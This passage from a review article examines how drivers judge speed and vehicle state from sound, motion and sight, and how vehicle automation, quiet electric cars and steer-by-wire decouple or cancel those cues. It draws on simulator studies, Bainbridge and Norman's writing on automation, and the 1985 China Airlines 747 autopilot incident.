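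Motion helped people keep a steadier position in the lane, but it did not help them control their speed, even though the platform vibrated more strongly as the car went faster.

### Older and younger drivers

Older people may lose more than younger people when a car becomes quiet. Ramkhalawansingh, Keshavarz and colleagues (2016), in *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*, compared 20 drivers aged 18 to 35 with 16 aged 65 or over. All tried to hold 80 km/h with the speedometer covered. Half of each age group heard engine, tyre and wind noise, and the other half drove in silence.

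Across both age groups, the standard deviation of speed was 9.4 km/h in silence and 5.1 km/h with sound. Sound had no statistically significant overall effect on average speed, so silence mainly made speed less steady. Older drivers benefited more from sound. Ramkhalawansingh and colleagues conclude that sound made both age groups steadier, but when they tested each group separately, they found a difference only among the older drivers.

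They suggest that the brain combines the senses more strongly in old age. Ordinary weighting by reliability could produce the same result if older people judge speed less precisely by sight. Suppose speed estimates from sound have a standard deviation of 4 km/h for everyone. Adding sound to sight would reduce the overall noise by 29% for someone whose estimates from sight also have a standard deviation of 4 km/h, and by 55% for someone whose estimates from sight have one of 8 km/h. Older drivers may also have learned to use engine sound over more years of driving.

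The comparison between the two groups of older drivers is also uneven. Simulator sickness forced 14 of the 32 older recruits to stop, and those who completed the silent drives averaged 74.5 years old, against 66.8 for those with sound. Among the older drivers in silence, the oldest varied their speed much more (a correlation of 0.83 between age and speed variation). The groups had performed similarly in a practice drive, but they could see the speedometer then, so they did not have to judge speed by sight and sound. With eight older people in each group, the study cannot separate the effect of silence from that of age.

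### When the senses disagree

Researchers can estimate the weight people give each cue by making two cues disagree slightly. If a virtual scene shows a movement of 100 cm while a sled carries the viewer 90 cm, a judgement of 97 cm implies a weight of 70% on sight. In *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, ter Horst, Koppen and colleagues (2015) used this method with a sled and virtual reality, and varied the quality of the visual motion between trials. The weights followed the reliability of the cues, even from one trial to the next.

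Other experiments fit the model less well. *Human discrimination of head-centred visual–inertial yaw rotations* describes a study by de Winkel and colleagues in which people judged their direction of travel by sight, by felt motion or by both. Their judgements with both were less variable than with the worse sense alone but more variable than with the better one. Optimal weighting should have made them less variable than with either sense alone. The review *Walking humans and running mice* finds that people broadly weight cues by reliability, but tend to give too much weight to signals from the inner ear, muscles and joints.

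Averaging two cues helps only when both come from the same movement. If a lorry in the next lane creeps forwards at a red light, a driver may briefly feel that their own car is rolling back. According to *Cross-Modal Plasticity during Self-Motion Perception*, inner-ear signals can help people tell an object's movement from their own.

When a simulator reproduces the car's motion at reduced strength, it creates a lasting conflict between what the driver sees and feels. Markkula, Romano and colleagues studied the effects of this conflict in *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator* (2018), using a computer model of a driver weaving between cones at 70 km/h. The model steers according to its estimate of how fast the car is turning, and at first gives sight and felt motion equal weight. If the simulator turns the driver at 40% of the correct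 rate, the estimate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% of the true rate, so a turn of 5° per second seems like 3.5° per second.

With this error, the model's steering became unstable and took more effort. In earlier experiments, people driving a slalom also steered with more effort when motion was missing, and they usually performed worse. With repeated exposure, they used less effort and performed better.

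The model can adapt by comparing each sense with the true turning rate and treating a sense with persistent error as less reliable. For a turning rate that swings smoothly between 5° per second left and 5° per second right, with the level of noise that Markkula and colleagues assumed, this cuts the weight of felt motion from 50% to about 5% and raises the estimate to 97% of the true rate. Steering more often or more strongly also improved the model's performance, so the improvement in people does not prove that they changed how they weight their senses.

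The model followed the path best when the simulator reproduced 60–80% of the motion. It then slightly underestimated the turn and started the next one earlier, which corrected a tendency to turn late. Several studies of human drivers also found the best performance with reduced motion, at 40–80% of full strength. This benefit may be specific to slaloms, where one turn follows another at regular intervals.

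### How quickly people adjust

People can quickly change how much they rely on each sense when keeping their balance. Honeine and Schieppati (2014) review experiments in *Time-interval for integration of stabilizing haptic and visual information* in which standing people suddenly gained or lost sight or a steadying touch. They adjusted in about one to two seconds, slightly faster after losing a cue than after gaining one. Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2014) found in *Dynamic Reweighting of Three Modalities for Sensor Fusion* that ten people relied less on sight when the visual scene moved more, and that this also changed how they used signals from their muscles.

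However, everyone has a lifetime of practice at standing with their eyes closed. A driver who changes from a diesel car to an electric one has to learn a new relation between sound and speed, which may take much longer. The weights in Markkula and colleagues' model settled after only two runs through the slalom, but the model had access to the true turning rate. A person would have to predict that rate from their own steering, so the two runs are weak evidence of how fast people learn.

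Changing the weights also cannot replace lost information. In the worked example, sight gets all the weight as soon as the sound stops, but the threshold is still 5.15 km/h. To do better, the driver would have to become more sensitive to the remaining cues, and training may help with this. Gabriel, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Multisensory visual-vestibular training improves visual heading estimation in younger and older adults*, found that people judged their direction of travel better by sight after practising with sight and motion together and receiving feedback.

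Practice may make drivers' speed less variable without correcting its bias. In Pandi's experiments, speed became steadier over four drives, but average speed did not change significantly. The speedometer was hidden, so drivers could not discover that they were going too fast. Ramkhalawansingh and colleagues let drivers see the speedometer for a minute at 80 km/h between test drives. These drivers' speed also became steadier, but they drove faster in the later test drives than in the first.

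## What automation removes and what it leaves

When a car takes over the steering and speed, most of the driver's cues remain. The road still streams past, the tyres roar on coarse asphalt, and the car pushes its occupants backwards, forwards and sideways. But the driver no longer causes these sensations and may stop noticing them. A driver can lose a cue in four different ways, which writers on automation often group together as a loss of feedback. The differences matter because a remedy for one kind of loss may do nothing for another.

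### Four ways to lose a cue

A cue is *absent* when nothing in the car produces it. For example, an electric car has no engine sound, whether a person or a computer drives it.

A cue is *unattended* when it reaches the driver's senses but the driver does not notice it. Someone reading messages in a Level 3 car may not notice that the tyres have begun to hiss on a wet road.

A cue is *decoupled* when the driver senses it but did not cause it. If the car pulls out to overtake by itself, the seat presses on the driver's back as in any overtaking manoeuvre, but the driver has not pressed a pedal and so has nothing to compare the push with.

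Automation *cancels* a cue when it corrects a disturbance so smoothly that the driver never senses the effect. A car that automatically steers against a crosswind may hardly drift in its lane.

The better a controller corrects a disturbance, the weaker the cue in the car's movement and the more the disturbance shows in the controller's effort. People who steer by hand feel that effort in their arms. Suppose a disturbance would push the car off course by an amount *d*, and a controller corrects in proportion to the remaining error *e*, with strength *K*. Then *e* = *d* − *K*·*e*, so the error is *d*/(1 + *K*) and the correction is *d*·*K*/(1 + *K*). With *K* = 1, half the disturbance remains as error. With *K* = 9, only 10% remains, and the correction cancels the other 90%.

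A 1,500 kg car that meets a 5% gradient at 67 mph needs about 735 newtons more force, or 22 kW more power, to hold its speed. If the driver kept the pedal still, the car would start to lose about 1 mph every second. Cruise control holds the speed, so the hill doesn't change optic flow or wind noise. The driver of a petrol car can still hear the engine working harder, but in an electric car that sound is nearly absent, which leaves the view of the hill and a slightly firmer push from the seat.

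### What is on sale in late 2026

General Motors has sold Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, since 2017 (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on approved roads but must keep watching the road.

Mercedes-Benz is adding a hands-free system for motorways at up to 130 km/h. According to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, it will arrive in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the US during 2027, with early-access programmes from December. However, the headline of Rivers (2026), *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, published the same day, describes it as already available in the US. A separate Mercedes system will follow a whole navigation route, including junctions and traffic lights, and is due in both countries in the first half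 of 2027. BMW will extend its Level 2 system to city and country roads in Germany from 2027, according to Chilton (2026), in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*.

*Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes the route-following system as "Level 2++", which is not a level on the SAE scale. Drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations while the system is running, so they keep some of the connection between their actions and the car's response that they would lose by handing over control completely.

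Eyes-off driving is much rarer. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022 and BMW in 2024, both at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. General Motors plans an eyes-off version of Super Cruise for 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, Compton (2026) reports plans for more models. An analyst quoted by St. John and Householder expects several companies to launch highway-speed systems around 2028.

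The rules on feedback mostly concern the automation rather than the state of the car. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires a visible takeover request and a sound or vibration. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2, requires the car to check that the driver is engaged and warn them if not. Neither requires manufacturers to convey engine load, grip or steering effort. The US does not apply either regulation.

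### Five cases compared

The table compares five cars with an ordinary petrol car driven by hand. The first three have petrol engines and conventional steering. "Not felt" means the cue exists but the driver's hands or feet are not there to feel it.

| Cue | Cruise control | Hands-free Level 2 | Eyes-off Level 3 | Quiet electric car, driven by hand | Steer-by-wire petrol car, driven by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
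| Optic flow | Speed decoupled | Decoupled | Decoupled, often unattended | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Engine sound | Decoupled | Decoupled | Decoupled, often unattended | Absent or faint | Unchanged |
| Tyre and wind noise | Decoupled | Decoupled | Decoupled, often unattended | Present, quieter with more insulation | Unchanged |
| Felt acceleration and braking | Decoupled | Decoupled | Decoupled | Unchanged | Unchanged |
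| Felt cornering force | Unchanged | Decoupled | Decoupled | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Torque in the steering wheel | Unchanged | Not felt | Not felt | Unchanged | Absent, with an artificial substitute |
| Resistance of the pedals | Not felt | Not felt | Not felt | Present, may differ | Unchanged |
| Loss of speed on a hill | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Drift in a crosswind | Unchanged | Mostly cancelled | Mostly cancelled | Unchanged | Unchanged |

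Drivers still feel acceleration in all three automated cars. Taking a bend at a given speed pushes the driver sideways just as hard whether the driver or the car steers, and the otolith organs in the inner ear respond to it. Automation may change how strong the sensations are, for instance by braking more gently than the driver would.

Engine silence usually comes from an electric motor or better insulation, and is likewise not an effect of automation. *Exploring How Drivers Perceive Spatial Earcons in Automated Vehicles* (Beattie, Baillie and Halvey, 2017) treats quieter cabins as a separate trend from automation, although both can deprive the driver of sound. The two are easy to confuse because some cars have both. Someone comparing a self-driving electric car with a hand-driven petrol car could wrongly attribute the missing engine note to the software.

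A fair test would need both kinds of car, each driven with and without automation. Ashby reports that Mercedes will offer its route-following system with every type of drivetrain, which will make such a test easier.

Steer-by-wire replaces the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels with sensors and motors. Torque from the tyres cannot reach the driver's hands, so a motor produces an artificial version. Designers can reproduce the lightness in the steering that warns of poor grip, exaggerate it or leave it out. The driver still controls the car's movement by turning the wheel and still feels the car respond.

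Combining steer-by-wire with automation could also remove the cue drivers get from the steering wheel's movement. In a car with a steering column, the steering wheel turns as the automation steers, so a supervising driver can see how much it is correcting. With steer-by-wire, a designer could keep the steering wheel still.

### Driving and riding

Even if decoupling leaves every sensation in place, a sensation is less informative to someone who does not know what command produced it. Suppose a certain pressure on the brake pedal usually slows a 1,500 kg car at 4 m/s². With 500 kg of people and luggage on board, the same pressure slows it at only 3 m/s². The driver feels the shortfall and presses harder. A passenger feels the same deceleration but cannot tell whether the driver braked gently or the car responded weakly.

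An automated system set to decelerate at 4 m/s² would brake harder to reach that rate, so the car's occupant would feel a normal stop. If that person then took over and pressed the pedal as usual, the car would slow less than expected.

The brain is thought to make this comparison by keeping a copy of the command it sends to the muscles, called an efference copy, and using it to predict what the movement should feel like. A driver can subtract this predicted motion from the felt motion and notice any motion that their own command didn't cause. A passenger can't do this because they aren't controlling the car. *Analysis of Driver's Head Tilt Using a Mathematical Model of Motion Sickness* (2017) uses this difference to explain why drivers and passengers experience different amounts of conflict between sensed and expected motion.

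Passengers get motion sick more than drivers do, which is evidence that the difference matters. In *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?*, Rolnick and Lubow (1991) exposed 22 pairs of people to the same nauseating rotation, which one person in each pair controlled. The experimenters matched the pairs for head movement, vision, activity and predictability, the usual alternative explanations. Those in control reported significantly fewer symptoms and felt less unwell.

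Car sickness also confirms that riders receive plenty of vestibular input. According to *Moving in a Moving World*, a review of motion sickness, car sickness comes mainly from horizontal acceleration that varies slowly, at less than half a cycle per second, as it does in stop-and-go traffic and on winding roads.

Researchers disagree about why control protects drivers from motion sickness. *Effects of decades of physical driving on body movement and motion sickness* favours the theory that people become sick when they cannot keep their posture stable. It found that experience of driving real cars affected how people moved before becoming sick in a virtual one. Posture makes a difference even without control of the car. The head-tilt paper cites experiments in which passengers became less sick when they tilted their heads into bends, as drivers do.

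Rolnick and Lubow matched head movements, which makes posture a less likely explanation of their result but does not prove that the benefit came from an efference copy. Sickness also does not measure knowledge, since a passenger who feels ill may still judge the car's speed well. The experiment shows that people respond differently to the same motion when they control it, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that they also learn more from it.

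### Bainbridge and Norman on automation

Researchers worried about people who supervise machines long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. The operators had little to do in normal running but had to step in when something unusual went wrong, which took more skill than ordinary operation.

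Bainbridge expected manual skills to fade without practice, especially the judgement of when and how strongly to act. She also noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and that operators need time to build up a picture of the process. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this, whereas a Level 3 driver may get ten seconds.

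Bainbridge also described how automatic control can cancel cues. It can "camouflage" a fault by correcting its effects until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and should monitor unusual changes as well as correct them.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989; published in a journal in 1990) blamed poor feedback more directly. Norman compared a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer. Both captains have stopped flying, but a first officer who has to keep pulling the plane back to one side would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot of the time made the same correction silently.

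One of Norman's examples involved no automation. In 1979, a first officer did not realise during a landing approach that the captain, who rarely answered the required calls, had become incapacitated, and the plane crashed. The case supports Norman's claim that poor feedback can cause trouble by itself. It does not show that good feedback would make automation safe, and it does not address Bainbridge's other concerns. For example, a driver with excellent information about the car could still be out of practice at steering.

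Norman thought that automation was most troublesome at an intermediate level, when it could do the routine work but could not handle every emergency or explain what it was doing. In a later essay on cars, he argued that human supervisors grow complacent after hundreds or thousands of uneventful hours. Beattie and colleagues also apply Norman's argument to cars, saying that automated vehicles lack continual feedback.

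### The autopilot that hid a failing engine

In another of Norman's cases, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could no longer keep the plane stable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gives a fuller account in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

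At about 10:11, at 41,000 feet, the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. It stopped producing power about a minute and a half later. The stronger thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the plane to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel left, by 6–10° at first and eventually by about 23°. The plane's heading changed by only 4° in almost three minutes. The captain had his hands off the wheel and was focused on the falling airspeed.

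The autopilot then reached its limit. The plane was already banking 20° to the right when the captain changed a setting to begin a descent, and more than 45° when he disconnected the autopilot about twenty seconds later. The plane dived, and he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

For most of this time, the autopilot cancelled the obvious signs of trouble. Apart from the airspeed, only the turned control wheel in the cockpit showed that the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not regularly check it. During the last twenty seconds, an instrument next to the airspeed indicator showed the bank, but no one attended to it.

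Norman says the crew did not have enough time to find the cause, but in the NTSB's account the captain knew about the engine fault and had more than three minutes to act. He did not know how hard the autopilot was working. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the fault and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", and that he would probably have been more alert to the forces if his hands had been on the controls.

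Making the autopilot's corrections visible might not have been enough. Norman took part in an informal simulator test based on a different incident. In that incident, a fuel leak unbalanced a plane, and its autopilot turned the control wheel to compensate. The flight engineer in the test had read the accident report but still did not notice that the wheel had turned.

Something similar could happen in a car. Suppose a lane-keeping system has to hold the steering wheel 4° to one side in a steady crosswind, then disengages and lets the wheel return to the centre. A typical car at motorway speed would begin to accelerate sideways at roughly 0.4 m/s² and move about 0.8 m in two seconds. That is most of the 0.9 m on each side of a 1.8 m wide car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane.

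Unlike the 747's captain, who flew into cloud and lost his sense of which way was up, drivers can see lane markings and will notice a drift almost at once. At Level 2, a driver with hands on the wheel can also feel the steering correction, and a car can stop, whereas a plane in flight cannot. But the driver usually has no trained colleague to help and has far less time. The 747 case applies best to slow changes that lane markings do not reveal, such as a tyre losing pressure or a road becoming slippery.

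### In, on and out of the loop

A driver who neither steers nor pays attention has lost more than one who only lets go of the wheel. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, propose three terms for these states, after discussions between researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan:

- **In the loop:** the driver physically controls the car and monitors the situation.
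- **On the loop:** the driver does not control the car but still monitors the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not they control the car.

Level 2 is meant to keep drivers on the loop, while Level 3 lets them leave it. A daydreaming driver in a car without automation is also out of the loop. Merat and colleagues treat the states as points on a continuum, since a system can steer and still let the driver feel its forces through the wheel. Cues are mainly decoupled and cancelled for drivers on the loop, and many also go unattended when drivers are out of it.

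Merat and colleagues say that automation makes the cues for controlling a car poorer, but the two works they cite for this are not about cars. One comes from research in which pilots who had stopped controlling a system were slower to detect changes in how it responded, which supports the idea that giving up control has a drawback. The other is by Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces. As Norman describes her account, paper-mill operators once walked the factory floor, where they could hear, smell and feel the process, but later watched it from a soundproof control room. Drivers of automated cars stay inside the machine, so the mill is a better comparison for a heavily insulated cabin than for automation.

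### The argument in four premises

Concern about automation and the feel of a car can be set out as a chain of four premises:

1. Drivers use what they see, hear and feel to keep track of vehicle state.
2. Automation removes these cues or decouples them from the driver's actions.
3. This lowers the driver's situation awareness.
4. Lower awareness makes drivers worse at taking back control.

Drivers may not need all of these cues, which is the main objection to the claim that they use them. Deaf people drive without engine sound, and anyone can read a speedometer. In experiments on sound, drivers usually kept a less steady speed without it, but many of these experiments gave them no speedometer. The evidence that felt motion helps people steer is stronger.

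Automation removes very few cues at their source. The claim that it removes cues is sound if it refers to decoupling, cancelled disturbances and forces that the driver's hands and feet no longer feel.

Drivers often look away when the car drives itself, which could explain a fall in awareness more simply than altered cues. A driver who uses the freed attention to look around might even become more aware of traffic. To separate the effect of cues from that of attention, an experiment has to change the cues while keeping the driver's attention the same, or measure both.

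The last premise is that drivers take over badly because they do not know what is going on. Mole and colleagues describe a driver who hands over control at low speed on a dry road and takes it back at higher speed after rain. A driver who notices the change can slow down as a precaution, but they also need to learn how the car now responds to the steering wheel, and knowing that the road is wet does not tell them how far to turn it. Decoupling could therefore make a takeover worse even when the driver's situation awareness is good, which is a reason to measure steering after a takeover as well as reaction time.

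## Situation awareness when feedback is reduced

The human-factors researchers Guy Walker, Neville Stanton and Mark Young ran the most direct tests of whether drivers know less about what is going on when a car gives them less feedback. Between 2001 and 2008, they published studies of drivers in cars with more or less feedback and in a simulator that added or removed it. Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, so the results depend heavily on how they measured it.

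### Three ways to measure awareness

*Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* lists six ways researchers measure situation awareness: questions during a pause in the task, questions while it continues, self-ratings, observer ratings, performance, and signs of how a person gathers information, such as eye movements. Walker, Stanton and Young used recall questions and self-ratings, and had drivers think aloud.

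In a typical recall test, the researcher freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks the driver what was happening just before the freeze, such as how fast the car was going or what was in the next lane. The score is the percentage of correct answers, including lucky guesses. With four options per question, a driver who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5%.

Such a test can miss knowledge that drivers use and then forget. A driver who changes gear when the engine sounds right may be unable to say, ten seconds later, how it sounded. After the first freeze, drivers also know what kind of question to expect, so they may start memorising road signs they would normally ignore. Festa, Bracken and colleagues (2024) add in *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction* that questions during or after a task capture awareness only at single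 moments. They examined whether brain activity sensors could track it continuously.

In think-aloud studies, drivers describe what they are noticing and deciding, and researchers sort the remarks into categories and count them. The method works on real roads, where researchers cannot pause the traffic. Banks, Harvey and Stanton (2014), in *What the drivers do and do not tell you*, also used it in a simulator to study the thinking behind drivers' actions in emergencies. But practised drivers control speed and steering largely without putting it into words, so they may not mention the feel of the car even when they are using it. Talkative drivers will also appear more aware than quiet ones.

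The simplest way to measure situation awareness is to have drivers rate, after the drive, how well they understood what was happening. A driver who never saw a van alongside has no reason to give a lower score. Endsley has concluded that such ratings reflect people's confidence in what they know and do not correlate with objective measures.

### Comparisons between cars on the road

Walker, Stanton and Young (2001), in *An on-road investigation of vehicle feedback and its role in driver cognition*, had 12 people think aloud while driving their own cars around a 14-mile route. They used each car's mechanical specification to class it as high or low in feedback, roughly the difference between an enthusiast's car and an average one. The two groups of drivers differed in what they said about their thinking.

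People choose their own cars, and someone who enjoys driving may both buy an enthusiast's car and pay closer attention to the road. The drivers also filled in questionnaires on driving style and on locus of control, meaning how far they believed their own actions determine what happens to them. Their answers could reveal an obvious mismatch between the groups, but 12 people are too few to adjust for it reliably.

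Drivers also say more about a car that gives them more feedback. They will probably mention tugging steering and a loud engine, so counting their remarks will make them seem more aware of the car. The count would not be evidence that drivers of quieter cars knew less about the traffic.

Walker, Stanton and Young (2007), in *What's happened to car design?*, compared modern cars with older ones that gave more feedback. Ten people drove on real roads, and those in the older cars had statistically better situation awareness.

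If five people drove older cars and five drove newer ones, an ordinary t-test would reach significance only if the two averages differed by about 1.5 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average driver of an older car above about 93% of the drivers of newer ones. When only very large differences can reach significance, those that do often exaggerate the true effect.

The paper's subtitle refers to 15 years of progress, and car design changed in many ways besides feedback over that time. Older cars tend to have thinner roof pillars, which hide less of the road. They also have fewer driver aids, so the driver has to do more. An owner may also listen more carefully to an ageing engine. Any of these differences could affect awareness.

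Walker and colleagues consider the result important for safety because poor situation awareness reportedly causes more accidents than improper speed or poor technique. If quieter cars reduced drivers' awareness, the loss would therefore be serious, but a study of ten drivers in different cars cannot establish that quietness is the cause.

### Adding and removing feedback in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can change the feedback while keeping the car, road and traffic the same. In *The ironies of vehicle feedback in car design*, Walker, Stanton and Young (2006) used the driving simulator at Brunel University to present or remove different kinds of non-visual feedback, then tested what drivers could recall. Drivers' situation awareness changed with the feedback, and sound had a particularly prominent effect.

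This agrees with the experiments in which drivers held a less steady speed in silence. But sound may have stood out partly because simulators reproduce it better than motion, so it might stand out in a simulator even if it doesn't in a real car. Loudspeakers can reproduce cabin noise closely, whereas even a moving simulator can only imitate sustained acceleration. The graphics of the time may also have given people less to see, making them rely more on what they heard.

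The result also depends on the questions in the recall test. Sound carries a lot of information about the car's speed and engine but very little about a cyclist ahead, so a test with many questions about the car would make sound seem more important than a test about traffic would.

Drivers in the simulator also rated their own awareness, but these ratings did not follow the changes in recall, and the drivers showed little sign of knowing that their awareness had fallen. Walker and colleagues contrast this with drivers' sensitivity to the feel of a car. In the 1950s, Joy and Hartley reported that most drivers could feel whether a medium-size saloon had a fairly heavy passenger in the back, which is plausible given the 5% threshold that truck testers later achieved.

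Drivers can be good at noticing that a car feels different but poor at noticing that they have lost situation awareness. They only have to compare two sensations to detect a change in feel, but they would have to know about things they had failed to perceive to detect a loss of awareness.

Walker, Stanton and Young (2008), in *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)*, compared the measures in three experiments. Recall questions and thinking aloud both detected an effect of feedback on awareness, while self-ratings again gave different results. The agreement between the first two is useful because they have different weaknesses. Recall questions depend on later memory, and thinking aloud favours talkative people. Walker, Stanton and Young concluded that trends in car design may be reducing awareness.

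It is less certain that drivers fail to notice the loss. People who rate their awareness from low to high need a standard of comparison, and most will probably use their normal driving. Someone who has driven the simulator only in silence cannot know how much more they would have noticed with sound. In a small sample, a slight fall in ratings could also fail to reach statistical significance. A stronger test would have each person drive both with and without sound, then ask in which drive they knew more about what was happening.

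Walker and colleagues describe removing feedback as a way to imitate both drive-by-wire and increased automation. It imitates drive-by-wire better, because automation leaves most cues in place. The simulator results therefore apply more directly to quiet cabins and artificial steering feel than to a car that drives itself.

### Late reactions under automation

In a 2009 simulator study, *How do drivers behave in a highly automated car?*, Merat and Jamson compared 39 people driving by hand and with automation. Each drove on an urban road for about 40 minutes, half the time in each mode. The automation kept the car in its lane and held it at 40 mph, or two seconds behind the car ahead. Drivers took their hands off the wheel and their foot off the accelerator, but Merat and Jamson asked them to keep monitoring the road.

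Three times in each mode, the car ahead braked at 6 m/s², too hard for the automation to handle. The car braked because a vehicle had pulled out in front of it or turned across its path, or because traffic lights had changed to red. Drivers could see each situation developing about three seconds before the brake lights came on, and an alarm warned them of an impending collision.

Drivers braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead when driving by hand and 1.90 seconds after it with automation. A car at 40 mph travels 27 m in the extra 1.5 seconds. The shortest time to contact with the car ahead fell from 1.82 seconds in manual driving to 1.44 seconds with automation. When a vehicle pulled out, 37 of the 39 drivers braked only after the alarm, compared with 20 at the traffic lights, which were easier to anticipate.

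Merat and Jamson could not tell whether the drivers had lost awareness or had trusted the system and deliberately waited for the alarm. A driver who sees the car ahead braking but expects the automation to cope will brake as late as one who has seen nothing. Part of the delay may also have been physical, because drivers had moved their feet away from the pedals. Asking drivers about the traffic just before the alarm could have shown whether they had lost awareness.

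Just over half of the 38 drivers who answered a questionnaire thought they drove better with the system, but only three thought it helped them react faster to danger, so these drivers did not greatly overrate it.

George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University found a clearer gap between confidence and performance in a simulator study published in 2025. People covered about 6 km in automated and non-automated modes, rated their situation awareness and responded to hazards. The university's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* reports that people using automation travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicators flashing, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. Yet they rated their awareness higher than people driving by hand did.

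The distance a car covers before the driver reacts depends on the car's speed as well as the driver's reaction time. During a two-second reaction, a car travels 28 m at 50 km/h and 33 m at 60 km/h. If the automated car approached the hazards faster, part of the difference in distance would come from its speed rather than from slower recognition.

Nasser, whom Downes (2025) quotes in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, attributes the result to people coming to trust the car and paying less attention to what the automation is doing. The overconfidence resembles what Walker, Stanton and Young found, but the causes probably differ, since their drivers received less information from the car and Nasser's had less to do.

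Neither automation study separates the effects of losing cues from those of paying less attention, because switching on the automation probably changed both. An experiment could separate them by having people drive by hand and with automation, each with full and reduced feedback, while a camera recorded their gaze.

If removing engine and tyre noise lowered recall by the same number of percentage points in manual and automated driving, drivers would be using the sound equally in both. If removing it made no difference under automation, drivers had probably stopped listening, and making the car louder would not help. If removing it lowered recall more under automation, the sound would be helping to replace the information drivers normally get from controlling the car.

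### When automation raises awareness

Automation can also give drivers more time to watch the road. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed the existing experiments. They found that awareness could improve when drivers had a reason to look for things, and fell when they did something unrelated to driving. Some experiments used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers, and others used automation that also steered.

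| Test | What was automated | Result with automation | Result by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions, 18 drivers | Speed | 83% | 68% |
| Recall questions, follow-up with 20 drivers | Speed | 77% | 52% |
| Spotting pedestrians who step into the road, 28 drivers per condition | Speed | 33.6 of 56 | 31.3 of 56 |
| Remembering at least one of four road signs | Speed | 10 of 15 drivers | 14 of 15 drivers |
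| Spotting objects from a real military convoy, 12 drivers | Speed and steering | 47% | 39% |
| Spotting sheep and police cars while doing another task, 6 drivers | Speed and steering | 63% | 77% |

Most of the differences are modest and the samples are small. The road-sign result was worse with adaptive cruise control, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the automation had no effect. The convoy drivers were told to spot as many objects as they could, which is not how most people use automation.

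A second convoy study also found a benefit, using a better measure. Soldiers who report targets too readily will find more of them, so the researchers used a sensitivity index that accounts for false alarms. The index was 2.10 with automation and 1.85 with manual driving. For someone equally willing to answer yes and no, these values correspond to about 85% and 82% correct. Soldiers using automation also spotted targets sooner, after 5.75 seconds instead of 7.45. All the soldiers watched the road on screens inside the vehicle, so the results may not apply to driving with a direct view.

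Without such instructions, people often look elsewhere. In a simulator study that de Winter and colleagues describe, drivers looked at the road 72% of the time when driving by hand and 53% when the car controlled its own speed and steering. They used a DVD player 2.6% of the time when driving by hand, 4.0% with adaptive cruise control and 32.5% when the car controlled both speed and steering. In a real automated car on a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep even though the experimenters had told them that the steering might fail.

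The adaptive cruise control tests are the most useful for judging the effect of lost cues. Drivers no longer controlled their speed with the pedals, but they still had to steer, so they kept looking at the road. Their recall was better in both studies in the table that used recall questions. Breaking the link between the pedals and the car's speed therefore doesn't seem to lower awareness much by itself.

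A single situation awareness score can hide a loss of knowledge about the car. *Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* cites a model in which drivers need to know about navigation, the environment and other road users, their orientation in space, and the status of the vehicle. Suppose a test has 15 questions about traffic and five about the car. Driving manually, a driver gets nine traffic questions and four car questions right, for a score of 65%. With automation, the driver gets 12 traffic questions and two car questions right, so the score rises to 70% even though the number of correct answers about the car has halved.

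Simulator studies may also underestimate how aware drivers are when using automation, because fixed-base simulators don't reproduce the car's motion. About two-thirds of the experiments in the main comparison of workload used such simulators. In a road study that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers valued feeling the car slow down when adaptive cruise control began to brake, because it drew their attention to a developing conflict.

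Braking forces can also cause mistakes. In a test-track study of automatic emergency manoeuvres, people accidentally pressed the accelerator in 88% of braking interventions because their inertia carried them forwards. A fixed-base simulator would probably not reproduce this error either.

### Experience with partial automation

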